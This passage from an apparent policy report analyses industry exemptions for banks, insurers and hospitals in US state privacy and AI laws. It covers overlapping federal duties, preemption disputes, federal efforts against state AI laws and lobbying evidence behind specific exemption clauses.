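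California has the narrowest privacy exemption for finance, and its 2026 employment law apparently has no industry exemption, as predicted. But the employment laws in Connecticut and Illinois have none either, so California's result is not evidence for the prediction. The prediction cannot be tested in Illinois, which has no comprehensive privacy law.

The best test of whether AI bills copied the privacy exemptions would come from the seven states whose privacy laws treat finance and health differently, but only two of them, Colorado and Connecticut, have produced an AI text of this kind. Montana is also one of the seven, though Orrick and RMAI disagreed about whether its banks kept their exemption. Foley's chart supports RMAI's view that they did, because it shows the financial exemption covering only chartered banks, credit unions and their mainly financial affiliates.

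### What so few cases can show

Four states are too few to estimate how strongly privacy exemptions and AI exemptions are correlated. The six broad texts are also not independent, because three descend from or closely follow Connecticut's 2024 draft, and two pairs come from the same legislature, often with the same sponsor. If Virginia copied its exemptions from Colorado, the two states are closer to one observation than two.

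The only AI text whose exemptions fully matched those of a privacy law was a bill that never took effect. The three broad AI laws that legislatures enacted all exempted insurers, at least for insurance. One exempted most of what HIPAA entities do, and none exempted banks without a demanding test.

A state's privacy exemptions do not reliably carry over to its AI legislation. Colorado's AI legislation covered banks in 2026, and Connecticut's Senate did so in 2025, in the same document that exempted banks from the privacy act. A resident therefore cannot tell from the privacy law alone whether an AI law will cover a bank or a hospital. The sample is too small to show whether Virginia or Colorado is more typical.

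### Why the prediction missed

The employment laws lack the privacy exemptions because of where legislators put them. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, California amended its Labor Code, and Connecticut paired its notice rules with a change to its employment discrimination statute. These laws treat hospitals and banks like any other employer, so a rule added to them exempts neither by default.

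The usual reasons for privacy exemptions are also weak when applied to hiring. GLBA protects a bank's customers and HIPAA protects a hospital's patients, but neither regulates how the institution chooses staff. Some of the broad laws reflect this. Colorado's 2026 act still covers insurers and hospitals as employers, and the Texas exemption for insurers applies only to insurance services. The exceptions are Connecticut's 2025 HIPAA clause and the insurer clause in Colorado's 2024 act, which would have exempted hiring along with everything else.

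Bills that imposed heavier duties were probably also more likely to include exemptions. When Connecticut's Senate cut SB 2 back to disclosure requirements in 2025, it removed most of the exemptions in the same amendment. A bank has less reason to seek an exemption from giving a notice than from assessing every model each year. Virginia's bill, which was heavier than the Texas ban, exempted hospitals, which the Texas ban covers.

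The weight of a bill's duties does not fully explain its exemptions. Connecticut's 2024 committee text had heavy duties but no exemption for banks or hospitals, and Colorado's 2026 act reduced the duties in the state's 2024 act but widened the exemption for hospitals. The industries that pressed for changes may explain more of the pattern.

A state AI law without industry exemptions does not always protect people better. Connecticut's 2025 bill exempted hospitals, but it gave a refused car-loan applicant reasons and a chance to correct errors. The state's 2026 law exempts no industry, but it gives that applicant nothing because it does not cover loans.

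## Whether other law covers what the exemptions leave out

An AI law can exempt an industry and still leave people no worse off, if other law gives them the same rights. Defenders of sector exemptions argue that this is the normal case for banks, insurers and hospitals. Their argument has four premises:

- regulators already supervise the sector;
- the sector's own rules impose comparable duties on automated decisions;
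- duplicate rules cost more than they protect;
- federal law would preempt the state rule anyway.

The most important premise is that other law imposes comparable duties. If that is false, the exemption leaves a gap in people's protection and needs another justification, either that the protection was not worth its cost or that the state could never have enforced it.

### Who supervises the exempt firms

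The American Bankers Association told the White House that federally regulated banks already work under standards for AI risk covering model governance, fair lending, cybersecurity and the oversight of outside suppliers, according to FindKnowDo's *Bankers Urge Principles-Based Approach to AI Regulation; Preemption of State Law*. In April 2025, SIFMA, a securities industry group, joined other trade associations in asking a House committee to recognise the AI risk framework that bank regulators already use to examine banks (SIFMA, 2025).

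A supervisory examiner can ask for the evidence behind a credit model without waiting for a complaint, and may find an error that affected thousands of applicants who each thought their refusal was fair. A right to human review, by contrast, helps only the people who use it. But examination findings are confidential, so a refused applicant cannot see them or use them to get a decision changed.

Supervision also covers fewer firms than the exemptions do. CFPB's *State Consumer Privacy Laws and the Monetization of Consumer Financial Data* (2024) lists debt collectors, payment processors and payday lenders among the businesses that a GLBA exemption can cover. Bank examiners do not visit most of these firms. The trade groups' argument fits banks much better than it fits these firms. In an August 2025 letter, SIFMA (2025) and other trade groups noted that Connecticut and Montana had kept entity-level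 exemptions for banks and their "prudentially regulated affiliates" because of the GLBA rules that bind them. This argument therefore justifies the narrow exemptions in Connecticut, Oregon and Vermont better than the general GLBA exemption in 17 other states.

Hospitals and other health companies remain subject to some state law even where a privacy act exempts them. Connecticut's privacy act exempts HIPAA entities, but the state has separate laws on data breaches and security. The Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* describes a settlement with the dialysis provider Fresenius over a breach that affected about 348,000 people. Fresenius paid $116,085 and agreed to a stricter security programme. These laws cover the security of records but not the decisions a hospital makes using them.

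### The duties compared

The table shows what each law itself requires when software contributes to a decision against someone. Colorado's 2026 AI act is in the last row for comparison.

| Law | Notice that software took part | Reasons | Correction of wrong data | Review by a person | Testing for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLBA | No | No | No | No | No |
| HIPAA | No | No | Yes, for patient and plan records | No | No |
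| FCRA | No, only that a consumer report counted | Partly, through factors behind a credit score | Yes, for the credit file | No | No |
| ECOA | No | Yes, for credit | No | No | No express duty |
| Colorado's 2021 insurance statute | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2026 laws on AI in coverage denials (Georgia, Iowa, Utah, Washington) | Utah, on the insurer's website | Expressly in Iowa | No | Yes, before a denial on medical grounds | Washington requires fair use and periodic review |
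| Colorado's 2026 AI act | Yes | Software's role only | Yes | Yes, where commercially reasonable | No |

GLBA covers none of the duties because it regulates how firms share and protect data, not how they make decisions about people. Even its sharing rules let a bank pass data to its affiliates without offering customers an opt-out.

Besides protecting confidentiality, HIPAA lets patients ask a hospital or health plan to amend records that it uses to make decisions about them. The organisation can decline if the record is accurate and complete. If software placed a Colorado patient low on a waiting list because of a wrong diagnosis code, the patient could therefore have the code corrected, even though the state's AI act exempts the hospital. HIPAA does not require the hospital to rank the patient again, or to tell the patient that software did the ranking.

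Federal law gives a refused borrower a stronger right to reasons than Colorado's act does, and the FCRA notice also lists the main factors that hurt the borrower's credit score. Federal law is weaker than Colorado's act on most other duties.

Colorado's insurance statute directs the insurance commissioner to write rules requiring insurers to explain their outside data and models to the commissioner, maintain a framework for detecting unfair discrimination, and report the results. The AI act does not require anyone to look for bias. However, an applicant whom a life insurer refuses gets none of these documents, and the insurance statute does not entitle the applicant to an explanation or a review. The insurance exemption therefore leaves a gap in individual rights but not in testing.

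Ordinary insurance law could close some of that gap. Since January 2026, Texas insurers have had to give written reasons when they decline, cancel or refuse to renew a policy, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0012-25* (2025). The rule applies whether a person or software makes the decision. An insurer exempt from the Texas AI act's discrimination ban therefore owes a refused applicant more explanation than that act would have required.

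### Fair lending after July 2026

The ABA's mention of fair lending, once a good reply to the charge that nobody checks credit models for bias, has become weaker. Regulation B used to recognise the "effects test", which made an unjustified disparate impact a breach of ECOA. The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has deleted disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its fair lending examinations.

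The CFPB had already changed its practice by then. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A scoring model seldom leaves such evidence, which is also a problem under the Texas ban on intentional discrimination. A model can refuse applicants from one ethnic group more often simply because it gives lower scores to people who moved recently and that group moves more often.

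The CFPB's revised ECOA rule may not last. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes a lawsuit whose plaintiffs apparently include a company that helps lenders find and reduce bias in their models. State law still applies, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules of their own.

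How much customers lose when a bank is exempt depends on what the AI law requires. Colorado's 2024 act required firms to take reasonable care against discriminatory impact, so a bank exemption there would have mattered much more after July 2026 than before it. The state's 2026 act dropped that duty, so borrowers would not lose any protection against bias under that act if it exempted banks.

### Software that denies medical treatment

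Health insurers are the best example of sector rules that match or exceed an AI law. Insurers often use software in utilization review, the process of deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary and whether to pay for it. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington passed laws on this in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland already had them. RISE finds that all seven new laws share the principle that an algorithm does not make the final decision on a denial.

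The coverage laws require a qualified person to take part before the insurer can refuse. This is stronger than the human review in Colorado's AI act, which comes only after a refusal. California's 2024 law goes further and bars AI tools from making medical necessity decisions, as Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024) explain in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

State laws differ in how much human review they require when an insurer uses AI to deny care. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes new laws in Iowa, Utah and Washington. Iowa provides that AI may not be the "sole basis" for a denial on medical grounds, and requires a qualified reviewer to make the denial. Utah requires independent medical judgment. Washington's law is the most specific, requiring the reviewer to consider the doctor's recommendation and the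 patient's history and individual circumstances. A clinician who approved a list of software-generated denials without opening the files would plainly break Washington's law. The insurer would have more room to argue that it had complied with a rule that only bans reliance on AI alone.

Patients may also never learn that software was involved. Georgia's law does not explicitly require anyone to tell them, and Iowa's does not require AI-specific disclosure. Nebraska requires disclosure to each enrolled person and on a public website, according to Mondaq. Washington's insurers must report to the state each year the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI.

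Colorado's House Bill 1139, a new law on coverage decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the state's AI act. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026) lists insurers, pharmacy benefit managers, utilization review companies and managed care organisations among those the bill covers. The AI act exempts health plans because they are covered by HIPAA, and House Bill 1139 closes much of that gap. Without it, a Coloradan whose insurer used software to deny an operation would have had no right to a human decision under the AI act or HIPAA.

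The new law concerns whether an insurer will pay and has no counterpart for hospitals, so it does not help a patient whom a hospital's software places at the bottom of a waiting list. The coverage laws also leave out other insurance decisions, such as what premium to charge. Federal benefits law generally prevents states from applying their insurance rules to health plans that employers fund themselves, so many workers lack these protections. It would probably also block a state AI act from regulating those plans' benefit decisions, in which case the exemption does not take any protection away from these workers.

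New York has no comprehensive privacy law, but it took a broader approach to insurers. Since July 2024 it has required them to have a governance framework that oversees their use of AI, according to the *State AI Health Tracker*. As in Colorado's 2021 statute, insurers owe this duty to the regulator. Sector regulators seem to prefer this kind of rule, and most of the remaining gaps are in individual rights.

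### Evidence that people notice the gaps

The CFPB's 2024 report is the most detailed official criticism of the privacy exemptions. It urged states to consider removing or narrowing them, arguing that people had fewer rights over their financial records than over data that other businesses held. To show how little the federal opt-out achieves, the report cited a survey in which only 20% of people reported reading most or all of their main bank's privacy policy. It also cited the Government Accountability Office's concern that some institutions use the standard notice form to obscure how much data they collect and share.

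This is good evidence that GLBA gives people weaker rights over their data than the state laws do. It is much weaker evidence about automated decisions, which the recommendation did not cover, and the report does not count how many people the exemptions harmed. Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director at the time, also favoured stricter regulation of financial data.

The bureau has since marked its announcement of the 2024 report as archived. In October 2025 it issued an interpretive rule, *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025), that rejects the report's argument that the FCRA left states considerable room. The report based that argument on a 2022 interpretation, which the bureau now calls "manifestly wrong". The report's argument about GLBA does not depend on the 2022 interpretation, because GLBA itself sets only a floor.

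Connecticut's attorney general received almost 70 complaints under the state's privacy act between the office's 2024 and 2025 reports, and 22 of them involved organisations or data that the act might exempt. This is the only figure here that comes from residents' complaints.

That figure does not measure the exemptions for banks or hospitals, because many of the 22 complaints concerned people-search websites, which compile public records into online profiles of individuals. These sites benefit because the act excludes "publicly available information" from its definition of personal data, and that exclusion is unrelated to GLBA or HIPAA. The attorney general wants the legislature to narrow the exclusion and, separately, to drop the entity-level exemptions for HIPAA entities and non-profits.

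The count could also understate the problem. People who learn that a hospital is exempt have little reason to complain about it, and people turned down by software often do not know it was involved. There are too few complaints to measure either effect.

### What a second set of rules costs

If a sector's existing duties match those in a state AI law, a firm that already complies with them should find the state law cheap to follow. If the state law is expensive, it must require something new, and the exemption removes that requirement. This is the main difficulty with arguing both that the state rules duplicate existing ones and that they are a heavy burden.

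The industry can fairly reply that rules with the same purpose may still be expensive to follow if they differ in detail. Under the new coverage laws, for example, Iowa requires an insurer that denies or downgrades a request to send an attestation of the reviewer's qualifications to the treating doctor, but not the patient. Washington requires the insurer to disclose the reviewer's credentials to both, but only for denials. An insurer in both states needs two procedures, and it is hard to see what patients gain from the difference.

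SIFMA and its allies argue that frequent changes to exemptions make long-term planning harder even for banks that are still exempt. They point to Connecticut and Montana, where legislatures rewrote their privacy exemptions within a few years. A bank that must plan for a change in any of dozens of states pays lawyers to monitor them all. For a small credit union, that expense may be large relative to the number of customers affected.

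These arguments support making rules match, which legislatures can do without an exemption. Colorado has done so twice, with the credit for existing impact assessments in its 2024 act and the combined refusal notice in its 2026 act. These measures don't help with a duty that has no federal counterpart, such as human review, but the burden of such a duty comes with a new protection.

It is unclear whether human review of refused loans would be worth the cost. There does not seem to be a published estimate of what it would cost a bank or how many refusals it would reverse. Review would be hard to defend if it reversed only one refusal in a thousand and easy to defend if it reversed one in ten. Figures may become available in the first years of Colorado's act, if the attorney general asks for them.

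### Preemption under the credit reporting law

Only some exempt industries have a serious argument that federal law preempts state rules, and those arguments rest on the FCRA and the National Bank Act. HIPAA and GLBA generally let states adopt stricter rules, ECOA preserves state laws that give credit applicants greater protection, and Congress has left insurance regulation mostly to the states.

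The FCRA bars states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on eleven subjects that it regulates, including "the duties of a person who takes any adverse action". Refusing a loan is an adverse action, and Colorado's act imposes duties on banks that refuse one.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act preempts state laws on a list of subjects, and the dispute is over how broadly to read that list. In 2022 the CFPB read it narrowly, so that a state law was preempted only if it concerned a matter that the federal section on that subject addressed. On that reading, Colorado can require a lender to describe the software's role in refusing a loan, because the federal section does not deal with software. The CFPB's 2025 interpretation is that Congress meant to "occupy the field of consumer reporting". On that reading, a lender could argue that any state duty triggered by a refusal is void, at least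 if the refusal relied on a credit report.

Each reading has support in the statute's text. The bureau argues that the narrow reading makes the words "relating to" redundant, and it cites several court decisions that read the statute broadly. But it relies on a dissenting opinion from a 2023 Ninth Circuit case for one step in its reasoning. The bureau also concedes that it has no power to settle the matter and that firms can take such questions to court. America's Credit Unions' *Interpretive rule clarifies FCRA generally preempts state laws* quotes an official of that trade group who welcomed a "clearer, more uniform standard". The rule gives lenders a better argument, but a judge need not accept it.

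Even the broad reading is a poor reason for exempting banks in particular. If the FCRA displaces the Colorado notice for a bank, it should do the same for a landlord who refuses a tenant after reading a screening report. When a bank scores an application using only its own account records, the FCRA section applies little or not at all to the refusal, so the argument mostly fails.

### Preemption for national banks

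National banks also have a defence that other lenders lack. The National Bank Act preempts a state consumer financial law that discriminates against national banks or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a lower court had used the wrong test when it exempted national banks from a New York law on interest for mortgage escrow accounts. Courts must now compare the state law with those in earlier cases to judge how much it interferes. *Financial Services Perspectives* (2025) reported that the First and Ninth Circuits have since let state escrow laws stand.

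In its 2024 report, the CFPB considered it unlikely that general privacy laws would fail this test, because they resemble the contract and property laws that bind every business. An AI law that covers landlords, employers and lenders is similarly general, but its duties apply to lending itself, which is closer to a bank's core powers than handling a marketing list is.

The OCC would probably take the bank's side. Its consumer lending rule, 12 CFR 7.4008, already allows national banks to disregard state limits on credit terms, the use of credit reports and disclosures in credit documents. In April 2026 the OCC also declared that federal law preempts an Illinois limit on card fees, according to American Banker's *OCC's Gould vows to defend preemption 'as appropriate'*. Carney and Baker (2025), two ABA officials, warn that without such action, conflicting rules make it harder for banks to serve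 customers across state lines. State regulators and consumer advocates said the OCC's proposals on escrow interest would circumvent limits that Congress set after the financial crisis, as Bloomberg Law's *States, Consumers Blast OCC Push to Preempt Mortgage Escrow Laws* (2026) reports.

A court would probably find a notice requirement easier to uphold than a human review requirement. Banks already send a notice under federal law when they refuse a loan, so adding a paragraph to it interferes very little. Requiring a bank to have the decision reconsidered by someone with authority to reverse it affects how the bank lends, although the bank can still refuse the loan for the same reasons.

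The defence covers few of the firms that state privacy laws exempt. State-chartered banks, payday lenders and car dealerships do not have it. Since 2010, subsidiaries and affiliates of national banks have not had it unless they hold a national charter themselves, yet 15 of the 18 privacy laws that the CFPB reviewed exempted affiliates. These exemptions go far beyond what federal banking law could require of a state.

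A national bank does not need an exemption if federal law preempts Colorado's duties, and if federal law does not preempt them, the exemption removes rights that applicants would otherwise have. The industry's best arguments are that a clear exemption avoids years of litigation, and that a state which regulated only its own banks would put them at a disadvantage against national ones. The second argument is serious because state banks could switch to national charters, but it applies only if national banks first win on preemption in court.

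### Federal moves against state AI laws

The White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have tried since December 2025 to displace state AI laws for every industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows these efforts through November 2026. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. None of these measures is a statute, and EPIC argues that a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

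The FTC's proposal of July 2026 uses Colorado as an example. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the commission's theory is that a developer deceives users if it secretly steers a model's output towards some other goal, and that a state law requiring such steering would conflict with the FTC Act. This theory might have threatened Colorado's 2024 act if developers had altered outputs to avoid discriminatory results. It is much harder to apply to the 2026 act, because telling a borrower that software was used in refusing a loan does not distort the software's output.

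Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the president and the agencies probably cannot do. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for deployers, so a bank would still have duties to a refused borrower in Colorado. On 19 November Trahan called for letting stronger state laws on developers stand in those three areas too. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad preemption bill less likely there.

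The Senate may be less protective of state law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the draft's preemption clause covered deployers, everyone's rights under Colorado's act would be at risk, including those of tenants and borrowers alike.

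Two House privacy bills deal more directly with the sector exemptions. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers push national data privacy rules amid state preemption concerns* reports that the SECURE Data Act would set national privacy rules for most companies but exempt GLBA institutions and data. The GUARD Financial Data Act, H.R. 8398, would instead update GLBA. According to the ABA Banking Journal, it would let customers ask to see the data a bank holds, let former customers ask for its deletion, and require a bank to get consent before disclosing sensitive information. The bill would also preempt state laws on financial activities. In April 2026, 45 organisations opposed an earlier draft in the letter *Opposition to the Discussion Draft Amending the Gramm-Leach-Bliley-Act*, from NCLC.

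The GUARD Act would add to GLBA some of the rights that state privacy laws provide, so its sponsors implicitly accept that GLBA now lacks them. None of the rights in the sponsors' summary would give someone refused a loan a notice about software or a human review. Depending on how courts read "financial activities", the bill could also stop a state from providing either.

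## Who asked for the exemptions

Exemptions often remove rights that no other law provides, so equivalent protection elsewhere cannot fully explain why legislatures write them. The industries that benefit may have asked for them, but this is hard to prove because public lobbying records rarely describe individual clauses.

### What lobbying records show

State lobbying records name the lobbyist and the client, and some states also require disclosure of the bill, the client's position on it or the amount spent. Feathers and Ng (2022), in *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*, examined 31 states that had considered privacy bills and found that many do not make lobbyists disclose which bills they worked on. They counted 445 lobbyists and firms that represented five technology companies and two industry groups while the bills were pending. The count does not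 show how many of them worked on the privacy bills, since an Amazon lobbyist, for example, might have spent the session on warehouse taxes.

Colorado's records are more specific. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft registered 15 lobbyists who reported working on the state's 2021 privacy bill. But the filings do not show whether anyone asked for the exemption for financial institutions.

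Lobbying spending can be a misleading guide to influence. *Laboratories of Capture*, a study by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the campaign group Issue One, reports that Apple's lobbying spending in Washington State rose by 4,453% in the year of a major privacy bill. The new total was only $52,500, and it was not limited to that bill. In Connecticut, the State Privacy and Security Coalition, which represents technology, telecoms and retail companies among others, spent $4,055.50 in 2021–22, while Amazon spent $191,058.50. Yet Senator James Maroney, who sponsored the state's 2022 privacy act, acknowledged that its final wording was a compromise shaped in conversation with the coalition's lawyer, Andrew Kingman.

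### A test for influence

Better evidence comes from matching a specific written request to a later change between two versions of a bill. The match is more convincing if few other people wanted the same thing and legislators had no obvious reason of their own to make the change. Even a perfect match shows only that a group got what it asked for, since legislators may have already decided to make the change.

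The ideal document for showing who asked for an exemption is a draft bill with a lobbyist's edits on it. Zeng and colleagues describe one from Washington State in 2019, when a Microsoft policy director annotated a draft privacy bill and crossed out the sections he disliked. The bill did not pass, and few such drafts become public.

### Virginia's act and its copies

Virginia's 2021 privacy act is the best-documented case of a company writing a state privacy law. Its chief sponsor, Senator Dave Marsden, told Feathers and Ng that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, based partly on confidential company documents, reports that Amazon increased its political donations in the state tenfold over five years. Zeng and colleagues report that the donations rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020.

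Amazon wrote the draft, but that does not explain why the act exempts banks and hospitals. Feathers and Ng list what the technology companies wanted from state privacy laws: no lawsuits by consumers, a narrow definition of selling data, and tracking that continues unless people opt out. The list does not include an exemption for banks, and Amazon had less to gain from one than a bank did. The clause could have come from Amazon's draft or from an earlier Washington State bill that inspired the Virginia act. Marsden told a committee that he had spoken to dozens of stakeholders and considered many amendments, so a bank or hospital group could also have proposed it.

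Marsden also relied on the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) for neutral answers to technical questions. According to Zeng and colleagues, Amazon referred him to the think tank and told him that the company helped fund it. Feathers and Ng found that technology companies made up more than 75% of FPF's funders. FPF replied that large technology companies provide a small percentage of its money and that donors do not set its policy. The dispute matters beyond Virginia because FPF's analysts are among the main published interpreters of the Colorado and Connecticut acts.

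Industry groups then promoted Virginia's text in other states. The Internet Association, which represented large technology companies, urged Minnesota to "mirror" it, and SPSC asked Hawaii's legislators to drop a bill that departed from it. In Utah, Senator Kirk Cullimore introduced a bill based on wording from a lawyer for technology companies, and an SPSC lobbyist later helped him present a revised version. A state that copied Virginia's full text also copied its exemptions, so banks and hospitals could benefit from lobbying that other industries had paid for.

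Some sponsors copied the text without any lobbying. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021) quotes no industry request for bills in Illinois and Kentucky, whose sponsors said they had not consulted industry. They said that they and legislative staff had looked to other states for ideas, and the resulting bills were close to Virginia's on key points. An exemption can therefore spread to a state where nobody asked for it.

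Connecticut's 2022 act may have gotten its hospital exemption through lobbying or by copying Virginia's law. Hospital and health-plan associations testified against a stronger privacy bill in 2021, according to Zeng and colleagues. The Connecticut Hospital Association later supported the 2022 act because it exempted HIPAA entities and non-profits, which looks like the result of a bargain. But Maroney told The Markup that a legislative drafter had prepared an earlier version by putting Virginia's language into Connecticut terminology. Virginia's text already exempted HIPAA entities, so the hospitals may only have had to defend a clause that was there from the start.

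### Connecticut reopens its exemptions

The test works best on Connecticut's 2025 amendments, because the requests and several versions of the text are public. According to Hunton's *Connecticut Office of the Attorney General Issues Annual Report on CTDPA Enforcement*, Attorney General William Tong had asked the legislature to limit the entity-level exemptions for GLBA and HIPAA organisations, narrow the exemption for credit reporting, and end the one for non-profits.

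The Connecticut General Assembly's *Raised Bill No. 1356* (2025) adopted most of this. It deleted the three entity-level exemptions and kept exemptions for the data that GLBA and HIPAA cover, but did not change the credit-reporting clause. At a hearing on 26 February 2025, almost every affected industry objected. The Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarises their testimony.

The Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 1356, An Act Concerning Data Privacy, Online Monitoring, Social Media* (2025) makes the most specific request. It asks legislators to keep the exemptions for non-profits and HIPAA entities that lines 265 to 270 of the bill would delete. The association argued that losing them would hamper work on the social causes of ill health, such as helping families with housing and nappies. HIPAA may not cover data from these community programmes, so the association was defending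 the part of the exemption that goes beyond HIPAA.

The Senate passed the bill 26 to 9 on 14 May, but the House never voted on it. The privacy amendments became law in June through a different bill, SB 1295. The table compares the February requests with the text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted.

| Group | Request in February 2025 | Result in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Keep the exemptions for HIPAA entities and non-profits | Both kept |
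| Insurers | Define who would lose the GLBA exemption instead of ending it for everyone | Exempt by name |
| Banks | Leave the GLBA exemption as it was | Exempt by name, with conditions |
| Debt buyers and collectors | Keep the GLBA exemption | Non-banks lost it, except for GLBA data |
| Attorney general | End the exemptions for GLBA entities, HIPAA entities and non-profits | GLBA exemption narrowed; the other two kept |

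The hospitals' result passes the test, because the act restored the exemptions the association had asked for. But the association was not the only group to ask. The *Letter to the General Assembly* (2025), which it signed on 13 May with the business association CBIA and eleven other groups, made the same request for health-care providers and non-profits. LeadingAge Connecticut had also made it at the hearing. The act also left the law unchanged on this point, and a legislature needs less persuading to keep an exemption than to create one.

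The act follows the insurers' request less closely. They wanted a list of organisations that would lose the exemption, but the act lists those that keep one. Insurers stay exempt under either approach. The act's list also includes "insurance-support organizations", a category that probably covers the National Insurance Crime Bureau, which had testified that the bill would make insurance fraud harder to fight.

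Before SB 1295, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Amendment LCO No. 8326* (2025), which Senator Somers filed to S.B. 1356, had an almost identical list of insurers, banks and investment firms. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute for Raised S.B. No. 1356* (2025), the record of that bill's progress, shows no vote on the amendment. Somers may have written the list or taken it from a draft already in circulation.

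The amendment exempted brokers and investment advisers only if they complied with their regulator's rules on personal data, and the act dropped that condition. The committee's summary of testimony records no request for this change. Someone may have requested it privately, or a drafter may have removed the condition to simplify the clause.

### Maine's bankers

Bankers gave their reasons for an entity-level exemption most fully in Maine. In *Testimony to the 132nd Maine Legislature*, Steirman (2025) spoke for the Maine Bankers Association, which represents 34 banks. He supported two privacy bills with an entity-level GLBA exemption and opposed a third as drafted. He argued that a data-level exemption would cause lawsuits over which data it covered and discourage banks from using fingerprints and voice recognition to protect accounts.

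Steirman also argued that 12 of the 13 states with similar laws already exempted financial institutions as entities, so Maine should too. Each state that adds the exemption strengthens this argument in the next state, even if its legislature copied Virginia's exemption without thinking about banks.

He overstated banks' duties when he told legislators that banks are prohibited from selling customer data. GLBA generally allows a bank to disclose customer information to outside companies if it gives notice and the customer does not opt out. Maine is not among the 23 states with a comprehensive privacy law, so there is no enacted clause to compare with his request.

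### Insurers in Texas

For AI laws, the clearest claim of success comes from the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group. In April 2025 it published an announcement headlined *Insurance Achieves Full Exemption from the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The word "achieves" suggests that the industry worked for the exemption, but a trade group also has an interest in presenting a favourable clause to its members as a victory.

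The exemption in the final act is only partial, since it is conditional and does not cover insurers' hiring. The announcement came two months before the act became law and may describe an earlier version.

NAMIC probably sought the Texas clause, since it wanted similar treatment in Connecticut, where it was one of the three insurance groups that objected that February. But a headline celebrating the clause does not prove that NAMIC asked for it. Texas legislators could also have taken the idea from the similar insurer clause in Colorado's 2024 act.

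### Hospitals and banks in Colorado

Colorado legislators added the clauses for banks, insurers and HIPAA entities to the state's AI bill between its introduction in April 2024 and its passage in May, but no published request appears to match the change.

Requests for exemptions in the 2026 rewrite are no better documented. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the rewrite to industry criticism, constitutional challenges and recommendations from a state working group on AI policy, but does not connect any of them to a particular exemption. No published account appears to name the group that sought the wider hospital clause. Hospitals had an interest in it, and so did health insurers, because it also excludes their coverage decisions. Colorado's lobbying reports could show which of them worked on the bill, but not who proposed the clause.

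Most of the record on banks dates from after the act passed. In their responses to the attorney general's draft rules, lenders and banking groups tried to limit the new duties, but the responses do not show whether these groups had fought in the spring to keep their exemption.

Banks may not have fought hard to keep the 2024 exemption. A bank could reasonably prefer the small but certain saving from the 2026 act's combined refusal notice to an exemption it might never have been able to use.

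### Workday's model bill

The best evidence of a company's influence on AI bills concerns a definition that would apply in every industry. Workday sells software that employers use to recruit and manage staff. Laufer (2024), a policy manager at the company, told state legislators' national organisation that Workday's platform handles nearly one in four US job applications.

The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* describes a confidential model bill that Workday had shared with legislators. Its central parts closely resembled AI bills introduced in January and February 2024 in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington State. One line, which appeared with slight differences in at least six states' bills, limited the rules to tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be "the controlling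 factor" in a consequential decision.

This wording could leave out much recruitment software. An employer whose recruiter reads only the ten top-ranked files could argue that the recruiter controlled the decision, and the other applicants would then have no right to learn that software was involved. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the wording a loophole that "swallows the entire law". Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those in which an informed person uses AI's suggestions and remains accountable.

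The evidence of influence varies by state. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model, and his Connecticut bill matched the model's key language almost word for word. Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington State said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill. A press release from California Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quoted a Workday lobbyist as pleased to have contributed to her bill. In all three cases, the bill's wording is similar to a company text, and a public statement connects the two.

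Workday denied lobbying on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. The resemblance there may have come from legislators sharing drafts. A Workday executive presented to Maroney's multistate group of legislators on 1 March 2024, but all six bills had already been introduced by then, so that meeting cannot explain them.

Workday had less success with the final texts. Pluribus News reports that the company changed its position on California's AB 2930 from "endorse" to "support if amended" after legislators altered the bill. Colorado's 2024 act used a much broader test than "the controlling factor". The "principal basis" test in Virginia's vetoed bill was closer to Workday's position, but The Record's account predates that bill, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

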